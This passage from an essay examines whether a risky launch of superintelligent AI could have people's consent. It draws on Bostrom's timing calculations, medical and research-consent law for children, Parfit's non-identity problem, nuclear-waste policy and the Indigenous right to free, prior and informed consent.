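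Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer. Waiting reduces the risk of the launch, but some people die in the meantime. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, the best delay is usually less than ten years. He also expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly towards that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

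He adds several refinements, including risk aversion. He notes that few people would toss a coin for a doubled lifespan if tails meant immediate death. His main value for risk aversion, 0.26, comes from health economics. Under a standard utility function, someone with that value would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for a doubled lifespan, which still seems very bold.

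Life expectancy is also a poor guide to what people would agree to. In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of doom can be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. His simplest calculation would then favour a launch that was certain to kill 97 people in every 100, chosen by lot, if the other three lived for 1,400 years. The average would rise from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would agree to it. Bostrom does not propose such a deal, and he says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

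In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter predicts that people will ignore that limit, quoting the surgery metaphor as a general case for acceleration and retreating to the narrow calculation when challenged. The reply is that a complicated moral question may have to be studied one part at a time.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström makes a similar complaint and adds others. Bostrom counts only people alive today, while Häggström also cares about future generations. Bostrom mostly counts the length and quality of people's lives, but Häggström thinks most people's preferences are very different. He expects that if people were asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. He cites no survey, so this too is a guess about what people would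 say.

Häggström's most serious charge is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery comparison makes the omission conspicuous, because a heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation. Launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who feel well and would rather wait until it could be done more safely.

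### Different people, different limits

Scott Aaronson speaks only for himself when he sets his "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction he would accept, at 2%. *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, another LessWrong discussion, describes Jones's model as a way of calculating this parameter. Aaronson's figure happens to be close to the 1.9% that Jones finds for people with *γ* = 3 and no gain in lifespan, although the benefit Aaronson had in mind was protection from other threats, not economic growth.

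The 2% is meant for AI development as a whole. As Häggström warned, risks add up, and accepting a 2% risk for each release would leave humanity about an even chance of surviving 34 releases. To keep the total risk over 34 releases down to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. Häggström does not give his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the present risk. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

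Age and illness change the answer a great deal. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that a person should want to wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is her yearly chance of dying now, *m*₁ is her yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The table applies this to four people, assuming that a launch today would carry a 50% risk of extinction and that research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

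| Person | Years left without AI | Risk at which to launch | How long to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man with advanced cancer | 2 | Up to 82% | No time |
| A woman of eighty | 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| Bostrom's average person | 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| A woman of twenty | 60 | 13% | 13 years |

The formula treats the chance of dying as constant through life, which overstates it for the twenty-year-old woman. She is very unlikely to die in the next few years, so she should want to wait even longer than thirteen years.

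The risk people would accept also depends on their wealth. In Jones's simple model with *γ* = 2 and a 1% annual risk, the average American should accept a 4% chance of extinction. Someone who consumes half as much should accept about 11%, and anyone who consumes more than about $63,000 a year should accept none. Bostrom likewise expects poor people to favour an earlier launch because they have less to lose. Both conclusions assume that the gains from AI would reach the poor.

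People also care about their families. Bostrom grants that an old woman may prefer a slower timetable for her grandchild's sake, but he points out that the young have parents and grandparents to worry about, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. They may cancel out on average, but a grandmother who would rather wait and a grandson who would rather hurry still disagree, and neither has consented to the other's timetable.

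Averages can mislead in the same way when people's limits differ widely. If three people would accept risks of 0.1%, 2% and 20%, their average limit is about 7.4%, a risk that two of them would reject. The people in charge may also be unusually willing to take risks. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. A developer who consults his own preferences may therefore overestimate the risk humanity would accept.

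Even people close to a patient misjudge what the patient would choose. Bostrom cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues in which hospital patients aged eighty or over said how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would have decided for them consistently underestimated their reluctance. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value living longer, but it is also a reason to doubt claims about what billions of strangers would say.

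### When the patient can be asked

Doctors may presume consent only when they cannot ask for it. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, an American case about a surgeon who did not warn a patient of the risk of paralysis, the court excused doctors from the duty of disclosure when a patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to consent. The exception applies only if the harm from not treating the patient is imminent and outweighs the harm treatment might cause. Research ethics committees allow some emergency studies on similar grounds.

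The exception does not apply when there is time to wait for the patient's consent. In the Canadian case *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a surgeon performing a caesarean found tumours in his patient's womb and tied her fallopian tubes to spare her the dangers of another pregnancy. He may have been right about the danger, but the court held him liable because he could have waited until she woke up. Doctors also cannot presume consent when the patient has refused. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor in Ontario had given blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing it. The court upheld her award of damages even though the transfusion may well have saved her life.

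Most people are conscious and old enough to be asked whether they accept the risk. In India's 2024 general election, about 640 million people voted within six weeks. A worldwide vote on AI would be much harder, since some governments would not allow an honest one and many people would first need to hear about the risk. But pollsters could check a claim about what people would say without a vote, by asking a few thousand adults in each of many countries and giving them a fair account of the dangers and the hoped-for cures. Their answers would be better evidence than a utility function. Small children and people not yet born could not take part, so any consent on their behalf would have to come from someone else.

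Pollsters can ask people whether they accept the risk while researchers keep working, and the pause that Bostrom recommends before deployment would leave months for polling. A defender of the developers might reply that 170,000 deaths a day are an emergency, but an emergency would justify going ahead without asking only if asking took too long. Polling would slow development only if the answers gave people reason to slow it.

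The answers would almost certainly be divided, because the old and the young, or the sick and the healthy, stand to gain differently. A developer could cite the actual agreement of those who said yes, but the rest would have refused. To go ahead anyway, the developer could argue that the benefits justify overruling them, or that a majority has the right to do so, but could no longer claim that they would agree.

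## Consent on behalf of children and future people

Even if every adult on Earth voted to accept the risk from advanced AI, the vote would leave out the roughly 2.4 billion people under 18, nearly a third of humanity. Most of them could not validly consent. Older teenagers perhaps could, since English law lets even a child under 16 consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough. But toddlers and people not yet born would need someone to decide for them, and medicine and law limit what a proxy may agree to.

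### How to decide for someone else

Doctors and courts use two main standards when a patient cannot decide, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Under substituted judgement, the proxy works out what the patient would have chosen. If a woman in a coma used to tell her family that she would never want to live on a ventilator, they should refuse one for her. Under the best interests standard, the proxy asks what would be good for the patient, considering such things as pain, comfort and the chance of recovery.

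Substituted judgement needs a record of the patient's own values, and a baby has none. A father who says his newborn son would accept a risk from AI is therefore only giving his own opinion. An older child is a partial exception. If an eleven-year-old loves dancing, her parents should take that into account when choosing between two treatments for her leg, but they would still be serving her interests rather than carrying out a decision she was competent to make.

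Some ethicists would give parents more freedom than the best interests standard does. The paediatrician Douglas Diekema proposes a harm threshold, described in *The harm threshold and Mill’s harm principle*. On his view, the state may overrule parents only if their decision creates a significant risk of serious harm to the child's vital interests. According to *Harm is all you need?*, critics of the best interests standard complain that parents who took it literally would have to maximise the benefits to all their children at once while also looking after themselves. A harm threshold lets a couple move to a city for work even if the country air would be slightly better for their son.

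In *How should we decide how to treat the child*, Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023) defend best interests as the test English courts use in disputes over children's medical treatment. They argue that a person's freedom to run her own life does not extend to running someone else's. Parents usually know their child's fears and favourite foods better than anyone, but they may not know which treatment works best. Love can also distort their judgement. In the case of Isaiah Haastrup, a baby with severe brain damage, the judge warned of how "the flattering voice of hope" affects parents. A mother with cancer who hopes that AI will cure her has a further reason to distrust her judgement about what is good for her healthy daughter.

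The choice between these standards matters a lot in hospitals but probably not for a serious risk of extinction, which would exceed even Diekema's threshold. Parents can reasonably take their children on car journeys, although road crashes kill roughly one American child under 15 in 50,000 each year. Evan Hubinger estimates the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% a year or more, which is at least 500 times as high. If he overestimates the risk by a factor of 500, AI would be about as dangerous to children as cars, and parents might have the authority to accept it.

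### What parents may permit in research

The US rules for research on children set out in unusual detail what risks a parent may accept for a child. They are subpart D of the human subjects regulations, 45 CFR 46, reproduced in *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). An ethics committee must approve a study before parents can enroll their child. The rules call the parents' agreement "permission" rather than "consent", and sort studies into four categories.

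| Category | Example | Conditions | Whose permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk (section 404) | A reading test | The risk is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations | One parent may be enough |
| Greater risk, with the prospect of direct benefit to the child (405) | A new leukaemia drug for children with leukaemia | The benefit to the children justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good for them as under the available alternatives | One parent may be enough |
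| Greater risk, without direct benefit (406) | An extra bone marrow sample from a child who has already given several | The risk is only a minor increase over minimal, the experience resembles what such children already go through, and the study should yield vital knowledge about their condition | Both parents |
| Research that fits none of the above (407) | A vaccine trial in healthy children against a disease that might return | The study could help with a serious problem affecting children, and the US health secretary approves it after consulting experts and the public | Both parents |

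One parent can act alone in the last two categories if the other is dead, unknown, incompetent or out of reach, or has no legal responsibility for the child. Researchers must also seek the agreement, or assent, of children old enough to give it, and a child who merely fails to object has not assented. The committee can dispense with assent, and so override a child's refusal, if the study offers an important benefit that the child cannot get elsewhere, such as a leukaemia drug available only in the trial.

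These rules do not cover AI development, but they show how little a parent's permission can authorise. Section 406 would not permit a 1% risk of death, because that is much more than a minor increase over minimal risk and because healthy children have no condition for AI developers to study. A developer might appeal to section 407 by arguing that childhood cancer is a serious problem. The secretary would still have to find that the project followed "sound ethical principles", and each family could keep its own children out, which nobody can do with a global risk. The developer's best hope is section 405, which allows substantial risks to a child for that child's direct benefit.

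### The Baltimore lead study

A court case from Baltimore shows how researchers can exaggerate such benefits. In the 1990s the Kennedy Krieger Institute, a research centre associated with Johns Hopkins University, compared cheap ways of reducing lead dust in old houses. Landlords made partial repairs, and the researchers encouraged them to rent to families with young children. The researchers tested the children's blood for lead over two years to find out how well the repairs worked. Two families sued, alleging that the institute had found lead hazards in their homes and failed to warn them in time.

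The trial courts dismissed both claims because they thought the institute had no legal duty to warn. In August 2001 Maryland's highest court reversed them. In *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc*, Judge Cathell (2001) wrote that researchers had arguably used the children as miners once used canaries. He held that a parent cannot consent to enrolling a child in research that offers the child no treatment and carries "any risk" to the child's health. He quoted the US Supreme Court's 1944 judgment that parents "may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of their children.

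Taken literally, the ruling would have stopped researchers from drawing blood from a healthy child, because even a needle carries some risk. In October, in a second *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc* opinion (2001), the Court of Appeals of Maryland explained that it had meant only articulable risk beyond the minimal kind present in every activity. It added that its only legal conclusion was that the trial courts should not have dismissed the cases on the evidence so far. Judge Raker agreed that the families deserved a trial but thought the legislature should decide the limits of parental consent, partly because neither side had raised the issue. The National Academies' *Ethical Considerations for Research on Housing-Related Health Hazards Involving Children* (2005) rejected a ban on research without direct benefit and preferred the federal approach of weighing risks against benefits.

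*Grimes* is therefore a weaker precedent than its language suggests. But even its critics do not claim that parents alone may expose a healthy child to a substantial risk of death for the good of others. Cathell discusses a closer case, from Connecticut in 1972. A court let parents give a kidney from one seven-year-old twin to the other. The donor could expect a normal life with one kidney, her sister would probably have died without the transplant, and the court approved the operation only after outsiders had examined the parents' motives. Parents who accepted a risk of extinction to save a sick child would also be risking the lives of her healthy sister and everyone else's children.

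Defenders of the Baltimore study argued that the repaired houses contained less lead than most homes the families could otherwise have afforded. AI developers similarly argue that children will face the danger anyway, from a less careful company. This is a serious defence if true. But the researchers had not created Baltimore's housing shortage, whereas each AI company's progress pressures its rivals to hurry.

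The Johns Hopkins ethics committee also showed how easily people can invent a benefit. The researchers planned to take blood from a comparison group of children in modern housing, who had nothing to gain from it. The committee suggested that the consent forms say these children would benefit by learning whether safe housing was enough to keep their lead levels acceptable. Cathell saw this as helping researchers get around rules that protect children.

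### Whether cures and longer life are direct benefits

Whether AI offers a child a direct benefit depends partly on the child. Suppose an eight-year-old girl has a brain tumour and a year to live, while her healthy twin brother can expect another 75 years. Launching an advanced AI system has a 5% chance of killing everyone and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance of producing a cure in time to give the girl 70 more years. She would gain 13.3 years on average (0.95 × 0.2 × 70) and risk losing only a few weeks (0.05 × 1 year). Her brother would lose 3.75 years on average (0.05 × 75), and his only gain would be any protection AI gave him against later illness. Their parents would have good reason to accept the launch for her and refuse it for him, but the same launch would affect both children.

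If a successful launch would let the brother live 1,400 years, as in Nick Bostrom's simplest calculation, his life expectancy would rise from 75 years to 1,330. A proxy who counted only expected years would then accept the launch for both twins.

Section 405 also requires the balance of risk and benefit to be at least as favourable as under the alternatives, one of which is to launch later. A healthy eight-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying before 18. If a later launch would give him the same long life, waiting ten years is better for him provided it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points, so only the dying girl clearly needs the launch now.

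It is also doubtful that longer life from AI would be a direct benefit. A trial drug may cure the child who takes it. After an AI system is launched, people would still have to use it to discover a therapy, test the therapy and get it to the child, who may live in a country that cannot afford it. Ethics committees do not normally count the future usefulness of a study's results as a direct benefit to the children in it. A developer could reply that AI might shorten all these steps. But the benefit would still depend on what other people do with the system, and a proxy would need strong evidence of it before risking a healthy child's life.

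### People who do not yet exist

A five-year-old at least has parents who can speak for her and try to protect her life. As Wong points out, requiring explicit consent to a project that affects later generations would mean obtaining it from people who do not exist. Substituted judgement cannot help, since people not yet born have made no choices that a proxy could use as a guide. The best-interests standard seems more promising, because people in 2200 will presumably still want food, safety and freedom, but a proxy's choice may determine which people exist in 2200.

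Derek Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* introduces this difficulty with two stories about nuclear power. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. The same people would have existed if he had checked the tank, so his laziness was worse for them. In the other, a community chooses a risky energy policy because it will slightly raise living standards for two centuries, and a similar disaster then occurs. The policy changes how people live, whom they marry and when they have children. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child, so after two centuries nobody alive would have existed under a safe policy.

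The non-identity problem arises when a disaster's victims owe their existence to the risky policy that caused it. If their lives were worth living on the whole, the policy was not worse for them, yet it still seems wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the puzzle to the intuition that a choice can be bad only if it is bad for somebody.

An AI engineer who skips a safety check, causing a disaster two years later, resembles the technician, because nearly all the victims would have existed anyway. A government's decision to race towards advanced AI resembles the energy policy. It would change people's jobs, homes and marriages, and therefore which children they had. Within a few generations, nobody alive would have existed if the government had been more cautious. The people of 2200 could complain about a careless engineer of their own time, but it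 is harder to see how they could complain about the race.

Parfit also considers whether the missing consent matters. A surgeon may save an unconscious patient from blindness at the cost of a facial scar, because he cannot ask the patient and knows that the operation will not leave him worse off. Future people cannot be asked either, and the risky policy does not leave them worse off, so perhaps it needs no more consent than the surgery does. Parfit thinks the cases differ, because the surgeon gives his patient a benefit that makes up for the scar, while it is unclear whether bringing a person into existence benefits her at all. The community could also have had different descendants who never suffered the disaster.

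Parfit illustrates this second point with two fourteen-year-old girls, each of whom has a baby and gives it a poor start in life. One will soon become sterile, so she could not have had a child with a better start, but the other could have done so by waiting a few years. Only the second girl seems open to criticism, although neither has made her own child worse off. The risky policy is like the second girl's choice, because the community could have had descendants in a safer way. Parfit is inclined to think the objection to the policy is just as strong as if it had been worse for particular people. To defend that view, he needs an unfamiliar principle, that it counts against a choice if different people could have existed instead and had better lives. He admits he cannot answer people who reject this principle.

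If Parfit is right, the main objection to imposing a catastrophe on distant generations is that the world would contain worse lives than it could have, not that those generations didn't consent. This would be a reason to choose the safer policy even if someone could ask for their consent.

### Gold from the sky

Some philosophers think an act can wrong a person even if it leaves her better off. In a 1986 example from James Woodward, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saves his life but still wrongs him. The example is not decisive, because the airline could not have known about the crash, whereas people who choose a risky policy can know in advance that its victims will owe their existence to it.

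In a 1999 article on wrongful life, Seana Shiffrin describes a rich man who wants to share his gold with the people of a neighbouring island but cannot communicate with them. He flies over and drops gold cubes worth $5 million each, trying not to hit anyone. One cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man keeps the gold and admits that he is better off, but he isn't sure he would have agreed to the bargain. Shiffrin thinks the donor has wronged him and owes him an apology and compensation for his arm.

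She contrasts the donor, who only makes the islanders richer, with a rescuer who has to break an unconscious man's arm to save him from something worse. On this view, the rescuer needs no consent because he is preventing a greater harm, but providing an extra benefit doesn't justify injuring someone who hasn't consented.

The distinction counts strongly against imposing a catastrophic risk to make people wealthier, but how it applies to longer life is less clear. Bostrom could say that ageing kills nearly everyone, so treating it would be a rescue rather than a bonus. That seems right for an old woman near death, but less convincing for her healthy grandson, who needs no rescue for many decades and would probably still be alive if developers waited.

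Shiffrin's argument implies that having children is morally more troubling than people assume, because every parent exposes a child to pain, illness and eventual death without consent, and existence does not rescue the child from anything. Shiffrin accepts this, though she does not conclude that having children is always wrong. Readers who find nothing troubling about ordinary parenthood will think her principle too strict, but even they can accept a weaker version, on which a benefit nobody asked for does not excuse serious harm if there was a safer way to provide it.

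### Extinction and disasters with survivors

Who would be wronged depends on the kind of catastrophe. If AI killed everyone in 2035, it would kill children who are alive now, and their claims do not raise the non-identity problem. But the people who would otherwise have been born in 2100 would never exist, so they could not suffer or complain.

In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses Scanlon's contractualism to argue that the absence of future people wrongs nobody. The theory judges principles by whether people could reasonably reject them, and someone who never exists has no standpoint from which to reject anything. She also denies that the loss of civilisation or intelligent life would make extinction wrong in itself. In her view, it would be wrong only if it harmed existing people, through pain, early death or the distress of knowing that humanity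 was about to end. If everyone freely chose to have no children, extinction might wrong no one.

Critics reply that this leaves out most of what would be lost. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and their descendants might flourish for an immensely long time. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, so people have reason to preserve it even if extinction would not wrong the people who might otherwise have existed.

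Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong earlier generations who gave up their lives or comfort for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. The idea is surprising but not absurd, since people think that children can betray a dead parent by squandering what she saved for them. If Kaczmarek and Beard are right, the consent of everyone alive would not be enough to permit extinction.

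None of these replies shows that future people must consent to a risk of extinction. Suppose a launch has a 5% chance of killing everyone at once. People will be conceived after the launch only if it does not kill everyone, so none of them can be its victims. The consent argument against a quick extinction is therefore made on behalf of people already alive, including the 2.4 billion children. The loss of the future is a separate and perhaps weightier objection.

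A catastrophe with survivors would leave people who could complain about it. Parfit notes that someone who leaves a man-trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later, even though the child did not exist when he set it. Likewise, a disaster that killed half of humanity and ruined its farmland would harm children born in the following years, many of whom would have been born without it.

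Permanent loss of control to AI could have victims in every later generation. After a century or two, everyone alive would owe their existence to the events that put machines in charge. The people responsible could still have wronged them, even if some of them live in comfort. In a case Gregory Kavka published in 1982, a couple who do not want children agree to have a child and sell him into slavery for $50,000. He would not exist without the contract, and his life may be worth living, but almost everyone thinks the couple treat him wrongly. People born under machine rule could similarly object that an earlier generation gave away the power of later ones to govern themselves. Locke held that a father cannot bind his children by his own agreement. If he was right, a generation can hardly surrender control on behalf of all its descendants.

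### Trustees for the future

Some governments have appointed officials to speak for later generations. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner through a 2015 act. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews their decisions and makes recommendations, which they must take all reasonable steps to follow unless they have a good reason not to. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government abandoned it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental damage. But she could not have stopped the road herself, and the commissioner has no authority over private AI companies.

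Hungary's parliament gave its ombudsman for future generations stronger powers. Sándor Fülöp, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop and take environmental cases to court. Less than four years later, in 2012, a new constitution merged his independent office into a general ombudsman's office, where a deputy with weaker powers took over the role. The present generation can also remove a trustee it has appointed when he becomes inconvenient.

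Two recent international documents recognize the interests of future generations, but neither gives a trustee the power to block decisions on their behalf. The Maastricht Principles of 2023, adopted by a group of human rights experts, declare that future generations have human rights and that states should give them effective representation. The experts regard the document as a statement of existing law, but the principles bind no state. In September 2024, UN member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations and undertook to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations. They also took note of a proposal for a special envoy.

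A stronger trustee could help protect future people. US research rules for children in state care offer a model. Before such a child enters certain riskier studies, the review committee must require an advocate who acts in the child's best interests and has no other connection with the researchers or the guardian organisation. An advocate for future people could likewise examine an AI developer's plans, demand safer alternatives and perhaps delay a launch. Giving the advocate authority to consent to the risk would be harder to justify. Even a parent who knows and loves a child is not permitted to accept a large risk for that child without a compensating benefit, so it would be odd if an official could accept such a risk for billions of strangers.

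Even an official who could veto policies on behalf of future people could not claim to have protected particular people from harm, as a child's guardian can. If she blocked a risky AI policy, the people who would have lived under it would never exist, and different people would be born instead. Her job would be closer to looking after a public office for whoever eventually holds it.

### Burying nuclear waste

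Nuclear waste has forced governments to make decisions for people who will live thousands of years from now. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium-239, half of which remains after 24,000 years. In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for a permanent underground store. The Environmental Protection Agency's final rule of 2008 limited the radiation that people living nearby could receive from the store to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years. For people living after that, up to a million years, it allowed 100 millirem a year, almost seven times as much.

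Uncertainty about the far future may explain a looser standard for risks to later people, but it doesn't show that their claims are weaker. A guardian would serve a child poorly if she took more chances the less she knew about the danger.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette opposed permanent burial of nuclear waste in *Burying Uncertainty* (1993). She argued that geologists could not reliably predict how a site would behave over thousands of years, and that future people could neither consent to the risk nor obtain compensation from those who imposed it. Burial would also make it hard for them to correct a mistake. She proposed keeping the waste in monitored, retrievable storage for at least a century. Later generations would still inherit it, but they could move or treat it if they learned something new.

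Supporters of burial reply that her plan also burdens later people, who would have to guard and repair the stores, and that a war or an economic collapse might leave nobody able to do it. The objection is fair, and it shows that no way of handling existing waste can have future people's consent. Someone has to choose for them between a store that needs no guards and one that people can reopen. The best a proxy can do is compare the dangers and leave later generations as much choice as safety allows.

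A proxy who applied Shrader-Frechette's approach to AI would favour reversible steps. Developers could release a limited system, study it and withdraw it if it proved dangerous. They could not withdraw a system that had escaped human control, so a proxy would have much stronger reason to refuse it. The comparison with existing waste also makes the developers' case look stronger than it is. Spent fuel already exists and somebody has to store it, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligent system. Building one is more like deciding to produce the waste, when people could still spare later generations the problem.

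## Community consent and the Indigenous right to free, prior and informed consent

A government can ask the people who live near a proposed nuclear waste store whether they accept it, though it cannot ask the people of the distant future. Sweden and Canada have both asked local communities, and in practice planners have looked elsewhere when a town refused. The most developed rules on community consent protect Indigenous peoples. Under the standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), a people decides, by its own procedures, whether a project affecting it may proceed.

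Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is attractive as a model for consent to catastrophic risk because it seems to avoid the problem with individual vetoes. It lets a community block a project without letting any one person do so.

### What the four words require

In *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, explains what each word requires:

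- Free: nobody coerces or manipulates the people, who choose their own representatives and help plan the talks.
- Prior: the talks begin while the project is still at the design stage, before anyone has approved any part of it, and leave time for the people to reach a decision in their own way.
- Informed: the people receive accurate information in a language they understand, including the project's purpose, size, pace and possible harms, and whether its effects are reversible.
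- Consent: the people agree explicitly, usually in writing, to each phase of the project, and can review their agreement later.

These rules largely resolve Hansson's main complaint about informed consent, which is that the public can only accept or reject a finished proposal. An Indigenous people that dislikes a plan for an open-pit mine can propose a smaller mine, a different site or no mine at all, and the company is supposed to negotiate.

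The right to free, prior and informed consent belongs to an Indigenous people as a whole, and the Expert Mechanism says that individual members cannot exercise it. If a community of 1,000 approves a dam by 600 votes to 400 under its own rules, the community has consented, and the 400, like an outvoted owner in a block of flats, have no separate right to refuse.

### Treaties, the UN declaration and the Saramaka case

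International Labour Organization Convention 169, adopted in 1989, requires governments to consult Indigenous and tribal peoples in good faith, with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. It binds only the two dozen or so states that have ratified it. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples goes further, but it is not a treaty. The General Assembly adopted it in 2007 by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. Its supporters regard it as spelling out rights that existing treaties already protect, above all a people's right to determine its own future.

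The declaration's wording varies with the situation:

| Article | Situation | What states must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Moving a people off its land | Not relocate anyone without FPIC |
| 19 | Laws and official measures that may affect a people | Consult in good faith "in order to obtain" FPIC |
| 28 | Land already taken, used or damaged without FPIC | Provide redress, by returning the land or paying fair compensation |
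| 29 | Storing hazardous materials on a people's land | Ensure that nobody does so without FPIC |
| 32 | Projects affecting a people's land or resources, such as mines | Consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent before approving the project |

Two months after the vote, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave consent more legal force in *Saramaka People v. Suriname*. The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in Suriname's forests. ESCR-Net's *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* recounts that in the 1990s the government let private companies log and mine Saramaka territory without consulting them. The state argued that it owned the forests and minerals and could do what it wanted with them.

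The court held that Suriname had to meet three conditions before allowing such projects. It had to ensure that the Saramaka took an effective part in the decision, give them a reasonable share of the benefits, and have independent experts assess the environmental and social impact first. For large projects with a major impact on the territory, the state had to obtain the Saramaka's consent as well as consult them. But the court also said that a state may restrict property rights by law for a legitimate purpose if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and doesn't threaten the group's survival as a people.

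The anthropologist who advised and testified for the Saramaka wrote in a 2018 article published by the LSE that the ruling would make FPIC a requirement for major projects throughout the Americas. But Both ENDS, a Dutch environmental organisation, reported in *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting for their rights* that Suriname's government had barely begun to carry out the judgment.

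### A veto or a duty to seek agreement

Governments and Indigenous peoples disagree about whether a state may proceed when a people refuses consent. Canada voted against the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples partly because it feared that free, prior and informed consent would work as a veto. Governments that share this fear cite the words "in order to obtain" in articles 19 and 32. They read these words as setting an aim, so that a state may go ahead if it negotiates sincerely but fails to get consent.

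This reading can reduce consent to a consultation before a project that will go ahead regardless. It also does not fit articles 10 and 29, which prohibit relocating Indigenous peoples or storing hazardous materials on their lands without their consent. The UN Expert Mechanism thinks the word "veto" undermines the legitimacy of FPIC, but its own position comes close to one. It says that a state which proceeds after a refusal enters "a legal grey area" and must prove that its reasons are exceptional.

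In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), Canada's Supreme Court allowed the government to override a First Nation's refusal to let others use its land only if the government has consulted properly, its objective is compelling for the Indigenous group as well as for the wider public, and its action is necessary and proportionate. The action also may not substantially deprive the group's future generations of the benefit of the land. Colombia's Constitutional Court treats consent as mandatory in three situations: displacement, the storage of toxic waste and threats to a group's existence.

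In practice, FPIC is a qualified veto that is stronger when more is at stake. A government can probably repair a road over a people's objections, but it is not allowed to put the people's existence at risk. If AI developers had to meet this standard, the veto would be strongest against a serious chance of extinction. Developers also could not rely on profits to override a refusal, since James Anaya, a former UN special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, says commercial gain alone is not a valid public objective for doing so.

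Most FPIC duties fall on states, but companies face growing pressure to respect them. The UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for businesses, advises its members not to proceed without Indigenous consent. The FSC Indigenous Foundation's *New UN Guidance Strengthens the Implementation of Free, Prior and Informed Consent* describes a 2026 UN report that covers the whole life of a business project, not just its approval.

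### Who speaks for a people

It can be hard for a company to tell who has the authority to consent on a people's behalf, as with the Coastal GasLink pipeline in British Columbia. Most of the elected Wet'suwet'en band councils signed agreements with the company, but the hereditary chiefs, who claimed authority over the wider territory under Wet'suwet'en law, refused. Opponents could argue that the company had obtained consent from a colonial institution, because the Canadian government had created the band council system under the Indian Act. Supporters could reply that voters had at least elected the councils. The company built the pipeline, and police arrested people who blocked the route.

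The UN Expert Mechanism says that an Indigenous people must settle its own disputes over representation and that outsiders should not pick the representatives they prefer. The principle is sound, but a company facing two rival authorities still has to decide whose refusal to respect, and it has an obvious temptation to recognize whichever one consents. Amnesty International's *Indigenous Peoples, FPIC, Business & Human Rights* (2025) lists the manipulation of representative institutions among the ways FPIC fails.

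People's participation can also be used against them. In a case about Norway's order that a young Saami herder reduce his reindeer herd, the country's Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation in support of its decision, even though the parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism worries that such rulings will discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part. A citizens' panel on AI might hesitate for the same reason, since a developer could mention the panel in its next system card and ignore its advice.

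### The balloon that did not fly

The Saami have also stopped a project they had no legal power to block. Harvard researchers planned an experiment called SCoPEx to study whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. A balloon would eventually release up to two kilograms of material, such as chalk dust, about 20 kilometres up. The team first wanted to test the equipment, without releasing any particles, near Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021.

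In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the advisory committee of Harvard's solar geoengineering project. They objected that the researchers had arranged a balloon flight in Sweden without talking to the Saami, the Swedish government or the Swedish public. They also argued that solar geoengineering could have catastrophic consequences and would weaken the pressure to cut emissions. The next month the committee advised the team to consult people in Sweden first, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without launching the balloon.

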